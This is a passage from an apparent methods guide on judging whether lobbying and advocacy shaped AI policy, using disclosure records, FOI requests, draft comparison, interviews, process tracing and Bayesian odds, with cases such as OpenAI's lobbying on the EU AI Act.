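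Totals for the whole field need even more care. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts more than 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Someone who mentioned AI once counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else. These lobbyists represented 774 organisations, according to an analysis by the research group OpenSecrets in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*. Bloomberg Government estimated that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. American filings don't divide spending by topic, so the estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions. Much of Meta's spending, for instance, may have gone on privacy or child safety.

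Election spending is separate, and much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million that AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to groups that hide their donors and to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports AI safeguards, says it has raised $80 million. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of this came from Anthropic. The Campaign Legal Center includes Anthropic among the donors it counts, so the two totals probably overlap, and the whole $180 million should not be treated as money against regulation.

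These figures measure how much effort companies put into lobbying, not whether it worked, and companies make more effort when they have more to fear. During Anthropic's record second quarter, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took the company's models offline, and OpenAI's record came as the government delayed its latest model. Comparing spending with outcomes could therefore wrongly suggest that lobbying makes governments stricter. Spending is also a poor measure of influence, because a company can spend millions defending a law that nobody was going to repeal and nothing on a phone call that decides the outcome.

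The filings are more useful for deciding where to look next. Axios reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls that quarter and met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. An investigator could then ask all three for documents about export controls from those three months.

### Diaries, consultations and grants

Officials' diaries can supply the dates that registers lack. British departments publish lists of ministers' and senior officials' meetings with outside organisations, usually months late and with descriptions as brief as the "Catch up" in the DSIT log. European commissioners and Commission managers must also publish their meetings, and since January 2025 they have had to publish minutes.

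The US has no general rule of this kind. Presidents Obama and Biden voluntarily released many White House visitor logs, but Trump's first administration stopped doing so. The federal office that reviews draft regulations lists the outsiders who come to discuss each one, along with any papers they bring. Presidential orders don't go through that process, so it produced no such list for the order Trump declined to sign in May.

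A meeting may have taken place even if no public diary records it. The official drafting a clause of an incident-reporting rule may well be the best person for an adviser working privately to talk to, but is probably too junior to have a public diary.

When a government consults the public, the responses show what each organisation asked for and when. American agencies and the European Commission usually post them online. British departments often publish only a summary, so an assessor may have to request the originals. If eleven of forty respondents proposed a fifteen-day deadline, a nonprofit that suggested it in a memo has a weaker claim to have supplied the idea. An assessor can also compare an organisation's public response with its private memos, since any differences may explain why it wanted privacy.

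Grant records show who paid for the work. Several large funders of AI safety publish databases that list each grant's recipient, amount, date and purpose. Most American nonprofits also file a public yearly tax return, Form 990, which lists their income, top salaries, lobbying costs and larger grants to other organisations. The form can appear almost a year after the financial year ends.

The public copy of a nonprofit's tax return usually leaves out donors' names, and some groups, such as the Secure AI Project, don't disclose their donors. Private foundations have to list the grants they make, so an assessor can sometimes identify a donor by searching foundations' returns for the recipient. This fails when the money passes through an intermediary fund. Even a complete record of the funding shows only who paid for the work, not whether the funder chose the policy.

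### Freedom of information requests

Freedom of information laws are the best way to find out what people said in private, because they cover memos, emails and notes of meetings. The American law applies to federal agencies but not to Congress or the president's closest staff. It also covers the White House science office, which has hosted staff on outside organisations' payrolls. American and British authorities have 20 working days to reply and EU institutions have 15, though all can take longer. A British ministry can refuse a request if finding the papers would cost more than £600.

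All three systems let officials withhold some papers about how they reached a decision. In the US, this covers an agency's internal discussions, but the Supreme Court ruled in a 2001 water-rights case that the protection didn't extend to papers from outsiders arguing for their own interests. A requester is therefore more likely to get a lobbyist's memo than the official's reaction to it, though the reaction is what would show whether the memo had any effect. If the lobbyist phoned instead, there may be no document to request.

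### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

Perrigo's requests to the European Commission produced enough documents to reconstruct much of OpenAI's early lobbying on the AI Act. In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record, they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose AI systems as high-risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that the visitors made no specific request and that "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

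In the seven-page paper it sent in September, OpenAI recommended dropping a proposed amendment that would have made an AI system high-risk if it generated text or images that could "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". It suggested relying on a separate duty to label AI-generated content instead. OpenAI also wanted to be able to update its systems quickly for safety reasons, without a lengthy official assessment first. It asked for exceptions in education and employment, so that using AI to draft a job description, or exam questions for a person to check, would not be high-risk.

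The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. It put "foundation models", powerful systems trained on large amounts of data, in their own category with fewer duties, and OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported this approach. Legislators had also added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital-rights group, said the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

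These documents prove that OpenAI asked for the amendment's removal, and the June text matches that request. They don't prove that the request caused the change, because Microsoft and Google were lobbying too. Both argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes rather than those that build general-purpose systems.

The paper trail also has a gap between OpenAI and the Parliament, which approved a text without the amendment. OpenAI sent its paper to officials at the Commission and at the Council, which represents national governments. The company may have made the same case to members of the Parliament, or someone may have passed the paper on, but documents from the Commission wouldn't necessarily show either. ChatGPT's release in November 2022, two months after the paper, is another possible cause, since its popularity gave legislators a separate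 reason to rethink the rules for general-purpose systems.

OpenAI's reply that policymakers had asked for its views makes the case harder to judge. Influence is more plausible because officials who asked for the paper were more likely to read it. But they may have asked because they already doubted the amendment, in which case the paper mattered less. The invitation would help to settle this, since a request for arguments against the amendment would suggest existing doubts more than an open question about how GPT-3 works would. Either way, the EU's exemption for requested expertise doesn't obviously cover a recommendation to delete part of a law.

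The Parliament's text also changed before it became law. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has rules for "general-purpose AI models" instead of "foundation models". Developers must document how these models work, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models.

Developers have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk" to public safety, fundamental rights or society. As Fortune explains, the Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to make them do bad things, and report the results to the AI Office. They must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

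OpenAI therefore got what it asked for on the amendment, and its models were not labelled high-risk merely for being general-purpose. It would be too strong to say the same of the whole law, because the Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no special duties for general-purpose models and the final Act imposed several on companies like OpenAI.

### Comparing drafts and wording

Successive drafts show when a text changed, which narrows the search for who changed it. Fortune compared three drafts of the EU's Code of Practice. Under the first, companies were to treat large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk. The second dropped that term but kept large-scale manipulation that threatens democratic values or fundamental rights. Both drafts also included large-scale discrimination. In the third, from March 2025, risks to democracy and to rights such as non-discrimination were only "for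 potential consideration".

The change therefore happened between December 2024, when the second draft appeared, and March. American companies had recently stepped up their lobbying, and in February Vice President JD Vance had attacked European technology rules in a speech in Paris. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, thought the political climate might have played a part. An assessor can't tell from the drafts how much the lobbying, the political climate or the drafters' own second thoughts contributed. But the drafts, like the versions of Trump's 2026 order, show which months' emails and comments to request.

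The wording can narrow the search further:

1. Collect every official version and every outside document that could have supplied wording, all with dates.
2. Mark what changed from one official version to the next.
3. Search the outside documents for the new wording.
4. Search older laws, technical standards and consultation responses for it too, in case both sides copied from one of them.
5. Check which text came first. An adviser who saw a leaked draft may have copied the official.

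Matching wording is strong evidence of copying if two people would be very unlikely to write it independently, as with the awkward phrase "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic." If that phrase appeared in a nonprofit's memo from before the amendment, the memo would very probably be the source, unless both the memo and the amendment had copied from something older.

Unusual numbers work the same way. Many people might independently propose a fifteen-day deadline, but a seventeen-day deadline in both a memo and a law would be less likely to be a coincidence.

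Shared errors are even stronger evidence of copying. If a memo cites the wrong article of a treaty and the draft law repeats the mistake, it's probably not a coincidence. Mapmakers have used the same principle, adding fake streets to their maps to catch people who copy them.

Shared stock phrases such as "risk-based approach" and "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" are almost no evidence that one document drew on another, because they appear in so many AI policy documents. The same is true of some numbers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI and a 2025 California law both used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. If a memo proposed that threshold for a third law, the match would be little evidence that the law's drafters took it from the memo. AI models may also make matching phrases less informative, because a lobbyist and an official who ask the same model to draft a clause could get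 similar sentences without any contact.

An assessor can check for such coincidences by running the same comparison on documents that can't have influenced the law, such as those that appeared after it was final but were written by people who hadn't seen it. If these documents share as many phrases with the law as the memo does, the memo's matches are weak evidence that it influenced the law.

This method can miss influence. OpenAI's clearest success was a deletion, which leaves no wording to trace. The exemption that Leufer described matched OpenAI's request in substance, which is weaker evidence than copied text because many companies could have wanted the same thing. Government lawyers also rewrite the suggestions they accept, so the absence of shared wording doesn't show that a memo had no influence.

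### Documents from court cases

Lawsuits occasionally make public papers that no disclosure law covers. In discovery, the stage before a trial when each side can demand documents from the other, a company may have to hand over internal emails about its lobbying. These can show what staff wanted, whom they spoke to and whether they thought the lobbying had worked. Lobbyists write such emails without expecting outsiders to read them, though they may exaggerate to their bosses too. Much of what historians know about the American tobacco industry's lobbying comes from papers released through litigation in the 1990s.

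An assessor can't start a lawsuit just to see someone's files, though, and courts often keep sensitive documents sealed. The parties also choose which documents to request, so what comes out depends on what the lawyers need.

Discovery can reach small nonprofits too. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed Encode for messages about a California AI safety bill that Encode had supported. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind some of its critics, while Encode's general counsel called the subpoena an attempt at intimidation. A demand like that gives a group reason to write less down, even though its records may be the best evidence that its work made a difference.

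## Asking insiders and weighing what they say

A phone call may leave no document, so an assessor has to ask the people involved what was said. They may also know things that documents rarely record, such as whether an official had already decided when a memo arrived. But most of them have a stake in the answer, and a careless question can suggest what to say. An official asked "Did the nonprofit's memo help you choose the deadline?" might say yes just to be polite.

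### Bellwether interviews

The bellwether method avoids this problem by not telling interviewees which policy the assessor cares about. A bellwether is an influential person whose job requires following many policy issues. The Harvard Family Research Project, an evaluation group, developed the method, which has five steps according to Coffman and Reed, in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*:

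1. Choose the kinds of people to interview, such as legislators, journalists, business leaders and researchers.
2. Choose the individuals. At least half should have no special connection to the policy, since people who work on it would mention it anyway.
3. Arrange the interviews, revealing only the general subject.
4. Start with an open question about which issues are at the top of the agenda. Later questions can name the policy and ask who supports it, who opposes it and how likely it is to pass.
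5. Check who raised the policy unprompted and whether they repeated the advocates' arguments.

The group used the method to evaluate a campaign, funded by the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, for a preschool place for every three- and four-year-old in California by 2013. According to Harvard Family Research Project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda*, interviewees expected to talk about education policy for children, but the evaluators first asked them to name the three issues at the top of California's agenda. The evaluators interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, none of them funded by Packard.

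Coffman, Weiss and colleagues (2009) concluded in *Preschool for California's Children*, based on the whole evaluation, that preschool was now firmly on the state's agenda and had real support among policymakers. That didn't mean California would adopt it. Voters had rejected a universal preschool measure in 2006, and New America Foundation's *On the Cusp in California* (2013) still described a "two-decade struggle" to expand access. The 2006 vote also fell between the two rounds of interviews, so its publicity alone could have made people more likely to mention preschool in the second. The second round also added about 30 local leaders, and any comparison with the first should exclude them.

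Bellwether interviews would suit a campaign like ControlAI's. If British business leaders and journalists who had never met its staff began listing superintelligence among the country's top three issues, the idea would clearly have spread, though perhaps because of AI news rather than ControlAI. The method is much less useful for assessing a memo about a reporting deadline, because hardly any bellwethers will have heard of the deadline.

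An assessor can still ask the people who worked on the clause an open question, such as "Where did the fifteen days come from?" If an official mentions the nonprofit's memo before the interviewer does, that is much better evidence of its influence than merely agreeing that it was helpful. Not mentioning the memo is only weak evidence against its influence, because the official may have promised not to name the nonprofit.

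### What each witness has reason to say

Witnesses tend to err in predictable directions, depending on what they stand to gain.

| Witness | Usual bias | A statement that would count for more |
|---|---|---|
| The advocate | Overstates their own part | "The ministry had chosen fifteen days before we wrote" |
| The official | Plays down outside help, to look independent | "I took the number from their memo" |
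| A rival seeking the same change | Belittles the advocate, to claim more credit | "They had the idea before we did" |
| A friend, ally or funder | Flatters the advocate | "They joined late and changed little" |
| An opponent of the policy | Exaggerates the advocate's influence, to make the policy look bought | "The ministry would have done it anyway" |

The statements in the last column go against the speaker's interest. An advocate who wants a grant will probably say "we got the deadline in" whether or not it's true, so the claim is very weak evidence. The same advocate would rarely say that the ministry had already decided unless that were true.

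But the assessor has to work out each source's interest. A group that works quietly may deny influence it had, to protect an official or avoid alerting opponents. A minister accused of listening only to companies may be glad to credit a charity.

People who evaluate advocates know their bias well. Teles and Schmitt, in *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, observe that many groups present themselves as the decisive force behind any new law. Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2013), in *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*, write that groups evaluating themselves usually claim any favourable change as a victory, ignore the areas without progress and don't consider other causes.

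In *Measuring and Understanding Education Advocacy*, Whitehurst, Stuit and colleagues (2015) also tested how far other people's impressions can be trusted. They asked legislators and political insiders in Louisiana to rate the influence of several groups, including one that didn't exist, on a 2012 school voucher law. They later repeated the survey for bills in Tennessee and North Carolina. The invented group scored an average of 2.26 across the three states on a scale from 1 to 7, so people apparently credit almost any plausible name with a little influence.

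Respondents generally credited groups on the winning side with more influence than groups on the losing side. That influence may be why those groups won, but respondents may also have inferred it from the result. Respondents in Louisiana couldn't tell which tactics each group had used, even though the groups worked quite differently. So someone who generally thinks a nonprofit matters may have no idea how it affected a particular clause.

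The evidence is mixed on whether people overrate groups on their own side. In the 2013 analysis, respondents gave significantly higher ratings to groups on their own side. The 2015 analysis mostly found no significant difference, even in Louisiana, but its Louisiana comparison included only ten people from the losing side and could easily have missed a moderate bias.

### When two witnesses count as one

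If the nonprofit's director tells a funder and a journalist that the memo produced the deadline, an assessor who hears this from both has one source, the director, and should give it the weight of an advocate's claim. The assessor should ask every witness "How do you know?" until the answers lead to someone who read the memo or was at the meeting. Coffman and Reed describe a similar rule for advocates who rate politicians' support for a policy. The advocates also score their confidence in each rating, which is lowest when they rely on third-hand information and highest when they have dealt with the politician directly or have a trusted source.

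News stories can create the same false agreement. In interviews for a 2024 study, two experts separately mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for looser rules in the EU's AI Act. Bloomberg had already reported on his lobbying, so both may have learned of it from the news.

### Seventeen interviews about AI companies

That study was by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* They wanted to know how AI companies might achieve regulatory capture in the US, meaning influence that leads to policy against the public interest. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, one of them with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people from civil society, four of those in Europe. These were the channels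 of influence that came up most often:

| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby in private meetings, at dinners and at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research by funding it | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or share only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to expertise or fame | 7 |
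| Media capture | Pay for content or co-host media events | 7 |

Four interviewees thought donations and gifts were important. Only one mentioned deliberate delay, and only one mentioned flooding officials with information.

These numbers show what the experts considered important, not how often each channel changes a policy. The interviewer also showed them a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, so some may have recognised a channel they wouldn't have thought of themselves. In a bellwether interview, the interviewer would have shown the list last.

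The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company that builds general-purpose AI, so nobody in the sample could say from current experience what such a company was trying to achieve or whether it thought its lobbying had worked. Many interviewees came from groups that compete with companies for officials' attention, which gave them a reason to exaggerate the companies' influence. Yet most of them did not think companies had captured American AI policy. That answer deserves more weight than the counts because it went against their likely bias.

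The study also dates from early 2024, before any of the governments it discusses were enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. One interviewee thought that because companies had yet to commercialise their products successfully, they weren't using regulation to keep out rivals. That reason no longer applies. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) call AI companies' influence a growing threat to the rule of law, a harsher verdict than the study's.

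Several newer studies avoid interviews. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines Senate hearings, where witnesses know the public is listening. *Regulating AI* (2026) relies on reports by US state committees, partly because state officials are hard to recruit, and acknowledges that the policymakers' personal views therefore "remain unknown". Cairney, Williams and Head (2026), in *Interviewing policymaker elites*, argue that interviews with senior policymakers are now easier to arrange but politically harder, because policymakers have less incentive to share what they know.

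### Whom to ask, and in what order

For the fifteen-day deadline, the assessor would want to interview:

- the official who drafted the clause and the superior who approved it;
- the nonprofit's staff who wrote the memo;
- the insurers' association that wanted the same deadline;
- a company that lobbied against having one;
- an official or legislator who turned the nonprofit down.

Advocates rarely volunteer the names of people who turned them down, even though these people know what the nonprofit asked for and how convincing it was, and have no shared success to protect. The assessor should also look for names in officials' diaries and consultation responses, and ask each interviewee who else was involved, so that the nonprofit doesn't in effect choose who gets interviewed.

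The order affects what people say:

1. Read the documents, so that a wrong date or a missing meeting stands out.
2. Interview the advocate before the decision if possible. In Tennessee, Whitehurst and colleagues interviewed advocates while the voucher bill was under debate and again after its sponsor withdrew it, so hindsight couldn't change the first account.
3. Interview the officials close together, without naming the nonprofit, before they can compare notes.
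4. Interview rivals, opponents and people who turned the advocate down.
5. Write out each step between the memo and the deadline, along with other possible explanations, and find someone who can confirm or deny each step. Kane, Levine and colleagues, in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, also recommend looking for more evidence once there is a draft claim to challenge.
6. Take any contradictions back to the advocate, without revealing who said what.

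Memories fade quickly, but the people involved are often busiest when their memories are freshest. During a 2006 campaign for American immigration reform, evaluators couldn't reasonably ask the campaign's leaders for interviews and were losing information about the leaders' contacts with policymakers. The evaluators began holding short debriefs soon after each burst of activity, according to Coffman and Reed.

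### What to ask

The questions should start with what the interviewee saw and mention the nonprofit only near the end:

1. What did you expect the rule to say in early March?
2. When did the fifteen-day deadline first come up, and where did it come from?
3. Who wanted it, and who argued against it?
4. How do you know? Were you there, or did someone tell you?
5. What would the draft have said if nobody outside the ministry had contacted you?
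6. Which emails, drafts or calendar entries would confirm this?
7. Did any of these groups affect the clause?

The list in the last question should contain the nonprofit, other groups that lobbied on the rule, and one real group that had no part in it. An official who credits the uninvolved group is probably being polite or guessing. Including this group serves the same purpose as Whitehurst's invented group, but doesn't require the assessor to deceive anyone.

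### Protecting and reporting anonymous testimony

Before the interview, the assessor and interviewee should agree whether the assessor may quote the interviewee by name, quote them by role, or use what they say only to look for documents. Wei and colleagues obtained written consent, asked again before recording, transcribed the interviews on a private system and later deleted all identifying data. Removing a name may not conceal an interviewee's identity when only three people worked on a clause, so interviewees should see how the assessor plans to describe them and be able to ask for a vaguer description.

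Too vague a description makes the testimony useless, however. "A source familiar with the matter" could be the official who wrote the clause or the nonprofit's press officer, a problem that also affects the anonymous accounts of why Trump dropped the AI order in May 2026. Readers need to know at least:

- the person's role, as precisely as is safe;
- whether they saw the event or heard about it, and from whom;
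- which side they were on and what they stood to gain;
- whether they spoke before or after the outcome;
- whether the assessor has seen a document that supports them;
- how many people refused an interview, and which kinds.

Wei and colleagues provide part of this by giving each interview a code and listing the interviewee's role. Readers can see, for example, that the claim that politicians feel obliged to meet lobbyists came from an expert at a technical research organisation, not from either congressional staffer. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (2025) uses a less informative format, turning decision-makers' questionnaire answers into portraits such as "Alex", a policymaker at an AI research institute who reports having little influence there. The quotations are real, but readers can't tell from such a portrait whether Alex saw any particular decision being made.

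### Evaluating a secret campaign

Interviews have also been the main evidence about a secret campaign to influence a US Supreme Court decision. Several foundations spent more than $2 million on it in nine months, and the campaigners kept a low profile to avoid provoking opposition. In *Advocacy Impact Evaluation*, Patton (2008) describes how evaluators interviewed 45 people, including the attorneys who argued each side, none of whom knew the whole story. After also reading hundreds of documents and trying to rule out rival explanations, the evaluators concluded that the campaign had "contributed significantly" to the decision.

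An assessor can fix mistakes by letting key informants correct drafts and discuss their differences with each other. But informants who have talked are no longer independent, so the assessor should record each person's account first.

The campaigners feared that publicity would endanger their future work, so everyone at a review meeting agreed to keep the report confidential. Copies went only to people who had run or funded the campaign, and only on paper. Patton published the method and some general lessons but didn't name the case, so other readers can't check the conclusion. Even the full report doesn't show what persuaded the justices, because they and their clerks hadn't discussed their reasons openly. The evaluators had to infer the campaign's effect from other people's accounts, the written decision and scholarship about the Court.

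## Testing whether the work made the difference

If a law matches a memo, or an official remembers reading the memo, that is evidence that the memo mattered. How much this evidence should persuade an assessor depends partly on how often lobbying succeeds, because claims of rarer achievements need stronger evidence.

### How often lobbying works

The best-known American study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four co-authors. They randomly sampled 98 issues that Washington lobbyists were working on, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues from 1999 to 2002. On about 60% of the issues, policy hadn't changed by the end. Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

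The 60% figure shows that policies rarely change quickly, which is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have changed several. It doesn't measure how often lobbyists fail. Those who wanted to keep a policy won on the issues where nothing changed, perhaps without doing much, and some who wanted a change got one that was coming anyway.

Experiments can isolate the effect of lobbying because researchers choose at random which legislators get lobbied. In Michigan, Bergan and Cole (2015) arranged for constituents to phone randomly chosen state legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Professional lobbyists may have less effect than constituents. *The Limits of Lobbying*, by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments with real lobbying in two state legislatures, all with null results.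 But in *Social Lobbying*, Grose and colleagues (2022) found that a lobbyist won more support from state legislators by meeting them socially than by visiting their offices.

A null result doesn't prove that the effect is zero. State legislatures are small. If 50 legislators hear from a lobbyist and 50 don't, and about half of each group would support the bill anyway, chance alone will often produce a gap of ten percentage points between the groups. An experiment of that size could easily miss an effect as large as the one in Michigan. Four null results together are better evidence that the usual effect is small.

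These studies are only a loose guide to quiet work on AI policy. Legislators answer to parties and voters, while an official choosing between a fifteen-day and a thirty-day reporting deadline has much more freedom. A good memo is probably more likely to persuade that official than a lobbyist is to change a legislator's vote. The 98 issues are a better guide to large changes, such as ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence. Even for large changes, AI policy may move faster than most policy did around 2000, because governments are writing many of the rules for the first time.

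A campaign aimed at a parliament could run a useful experiment, but nobody can when only three or four people in a government make the decision. ControlAI, for example, could randomly choose which MPs to brief this year from those it hasn't met, then compare how many of the briefed and unbriefed MPs sign its statement.

An assessor who starts after the decision also knows that the policy changed, which these studies can't take into account. If the rule now has a fifteen-day deadline, the assessor only needs to find out who got the ministry to adopt it. The chance that it was the nonprofit depends heavily on how many others wanted the same deadline.

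### The four tests

Process tracing means testing a causal claim about one case by looking for the traces that each step would have left. In the deadline example, the nonprofit sends a memo, the official reads it, the official puts fifteen days in the draft, and the minister keeps it there. For each step, the assessor asks how likely a trace would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. Political scientists use the answers to distinguish four tests.

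A *straw in the wind* is evidence that is slightly more likely if the claim is true. Burnham announced his G20 initiative less than two weeks after ControlAI published the letter asking for one. This timing fits the claim that the letter influenced him, but Britain's coming G20 presidency gave him an obvious occasion to announce one anyway.

A *hoop test* is one that a true claim has to pass. If OpenAI's paper led the European Parliament to leave out the amendment on AI-generated content, someone working on the Parliament's text must have heard OpenAI's arguments before June 2023. Showing that nobody had would refute the claim. But finding a member who had read the paper would show only that the claim could still be true, because Microsoft and Google were lobbying too.

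A *smoking gun* is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist if the claim were false. An email from ControlAI to Alex Sobel containing the text of the superintelligence bill, dated weeks before he introduced it, would be very strong evidence that the group wrote the bill. Failing to find such an email would be only weak evidence that it didn't, since the group could have shared the text another way.

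A *doubly decisive* test settles the claim either way, but behind-the-scenes work rarely leaves records good enough for one. CeSIA says it wrote the section on AI behaviour in UNESCO's report. If UNESCO's working group kept a complete editing history, it would show whether CeSIA or someone else wrote that section.

The evaluator Barbara Befani points out that calling something a smoking gun doesn't show how strong it is. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, recommends estimating the two probabilities instead. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the trace favours the claim. A ratio below 1 counts against the claim. These invented figures show how the tests differ:

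| Test | Chance of the trace if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 15 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 48 | 0.05 |

A trace can be strong evidence of influence even if it was unlikely to turn up. Befani describes an evaluation in Jordan that found about 650 words of a recommendations brief almost unchanged in the city of Amman's official strategy. The evaluators put the chance of such extensive copying at only 1 in 100 if the brief had influenced the strategy and 1 in 100,000 if it had not. By their estimates, the copying was therefore 1,000 times more likely with influence than without it.

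### When a trace is missing

The "not found" column applies only if the assessor was able to look. If a ministry refuses to release its emails, the missing email is not evidence against the memo's influence. The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* recommends looking for indirect evidence of a step that left no accessible record, or for strong evidence of the steps before and after it.

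The Bank's evaluators had to do this when they studied whether its advice had shaped one country's reforms. They were unable to interview the national officials involved. Early evidence suggested that a local think tank's ideas had mattered more than the Bank's. The evaluators then learned that Bank staff had met the think tank about once a month, so they compared dated drafts from both organisations. Many of the ideas were missing from the think tank's earlier publications but appeared in early drafts of the Bank's report and later in the think tank's own report. The evaluators concluded that the Bank had influenced the reforms partly through the think tank.

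That is plausible, but drafts show only who wrote an idea down first. The think tank's staff could have suggested some of the ideas at the monthly meetings, and the Bank could have written them down before the think tank did. The same problem comes up whenever an AI safety group and an official talk regularly and only one of them takes notes.

The evaluators also found a speech in which the country's head of state cited the Bank to justify a change of direction. They hadn't expected this and counted it as strong evidence. The speech shows that the Bank's work had reached the head of state, but a leader who had already decided on a reform might also cite the Bank to make the reform look respectable.

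### Turning evidence into odds

Bayes' theorem, a standard result in probability, shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. Its simplest form uses odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose several groups wanted a fifteen-day deadline, and an assessor sees a 20% chance that the number came from the nonprofit's memo. The prior odds, meaning the odds before seeing the evidence, are 1 to 4. The assessor then finds a note in which the official proposes fifteen days and mentions the memo. If such a note had a 60% chance of existing when the number came from the memo and a 5% chance when it didn't, the ratio of those chances is 12. Multiplying 1/4 by 12 gives 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. These are the posterior odds, meaning the odds after seeing the evidence.

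The hard part is usually estimating how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, because a claim can be false in several ways. Fairfield and Charman (2015), in *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing*, therefore advise comparing a claim with specific rivals. Suppose that the memo and the rule share an unusual phrase, and that the chance of such a match was 60% if the official used the memo. If the only alternative is coincidence, with a chance of 2%, the ratio is 30. But perhaps both writers copied an older technical standard, which would make a match 90% likely. If the assessor thinks there is a one-in-five chance that this happened, assuming the memo had no influence, the chance of a match without influence rises to almost 20% and the ratio falls to about 3. An assessor who overlooked the standard would therefore overstate the ratio about tenfold.

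Fairfield and Charman also want the rival explanations to be mutually exclusive, so that their probabilities can add up to 100%. Befani doesn't require this, because a policy can have several causes. An assessor can address both concerns by listing the combinations: the memo alone influenced the deadline, the insurers' association alone did, both did, or neither did. Evidence that the insurers mattered then counts against "the memo alone" but not against "both".

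### The health campaign in Ghana

Evaluators have used these methods on advocacy campaigns, though the best-documented cases come from international development. Oxfam, for example, published an evaluation that used process tracing to study a campaign for free universal health care in Ghana. The coalition of civil society groups behind the campaign published a report criticising the national health insurance scheme. The authority that ran the scheme first dismissed the report but later changed how it calculated the number of active members.

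The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) uses the campaign to illustrate the tests. The increase in advocacy for free health care after the report came out is straw-in-the-wind evidence. The campaign also passed a hoop test, which required that there had been little coordinated advocacy beforehand, since the campaign could hardly have created something that already existed. The smoking-gun evidence was a statement by Ghana's delegation at an international meeting in Geneva that the report "was very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures".

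Delegates at such a meeting have some reason to be gracious, but an authority that has publicly dismissed a report has little reason to credit it later. Assessors of quiet work are unlikely to find a statement like this, because officials could mention the campaign's published report without revealing a private contact.

Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, use the campaign to show how evaluators can measure their confidence in a claim like this. If an evaluator starts with 0.5 confidence that the campaign contributed, and the evidence raises it to 0.95, the odds go from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 19. If the evidence raises it only to 0.75, on more conservative assumptions, the ratio is 3.

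The result depends heavily on the starting probability. Evaluators often choose 0.5 to favour neither side, but that is generous to a group that was one of many. A more sceptical reader who started at 0.2 would end at 0.83 with the higher ratio. With the lower, more conservative ratio, they would end at only 0.43 and still think the campaign probably hadn't contributed.

### The gorilla permits in Uganda

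Tourists pay for permits to see mountain gorillas in Uganda's Bwindi park, and part of the money goes to people who live nearby. In October 2014 the board of the Uganda Wildlife Authority raised that amount from $5 to $10 per permit, after a network of conservation and anti-poverty groups had pressed for the change. Research by the network and its partners had found that people kept using the park illegally partly because they thought the benefits were shared unfairly. After that finding, the network's chairman wrote to the authority asking for $10, and a network member who also belonged to the authority championed the idea there.

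This is closer to quiet AI policy work than the Ghana campaign is, because a letter and an ally inside the institution did much of the work. The evaluators used interviews to work out what might have happened, but minutes, emails and other documents did most to establish it. When Befani later scored the claim that the network had influenced the decision, she used only written evidence:

| Evidence | Chance if the network had influence | Chance if it had none | Ratio |
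|---|---|---|---|
| Emails or minutes in which people discuss the network's research | 0.77 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| The letter asking for $10 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| No sign of rival research with the same conclusions | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Board minutes in which a network member proposes the change | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives 165, which raises a confidence of 0.5 to 0.994. That seems too high. A member who wanted $10 might well have proposed it even if the board was going to choose it anyway, so 0.05 looks like an underestimate. Replacing it with 0.30 cuts the last ratio from 12 to 2 and the final confidence to 0.965.

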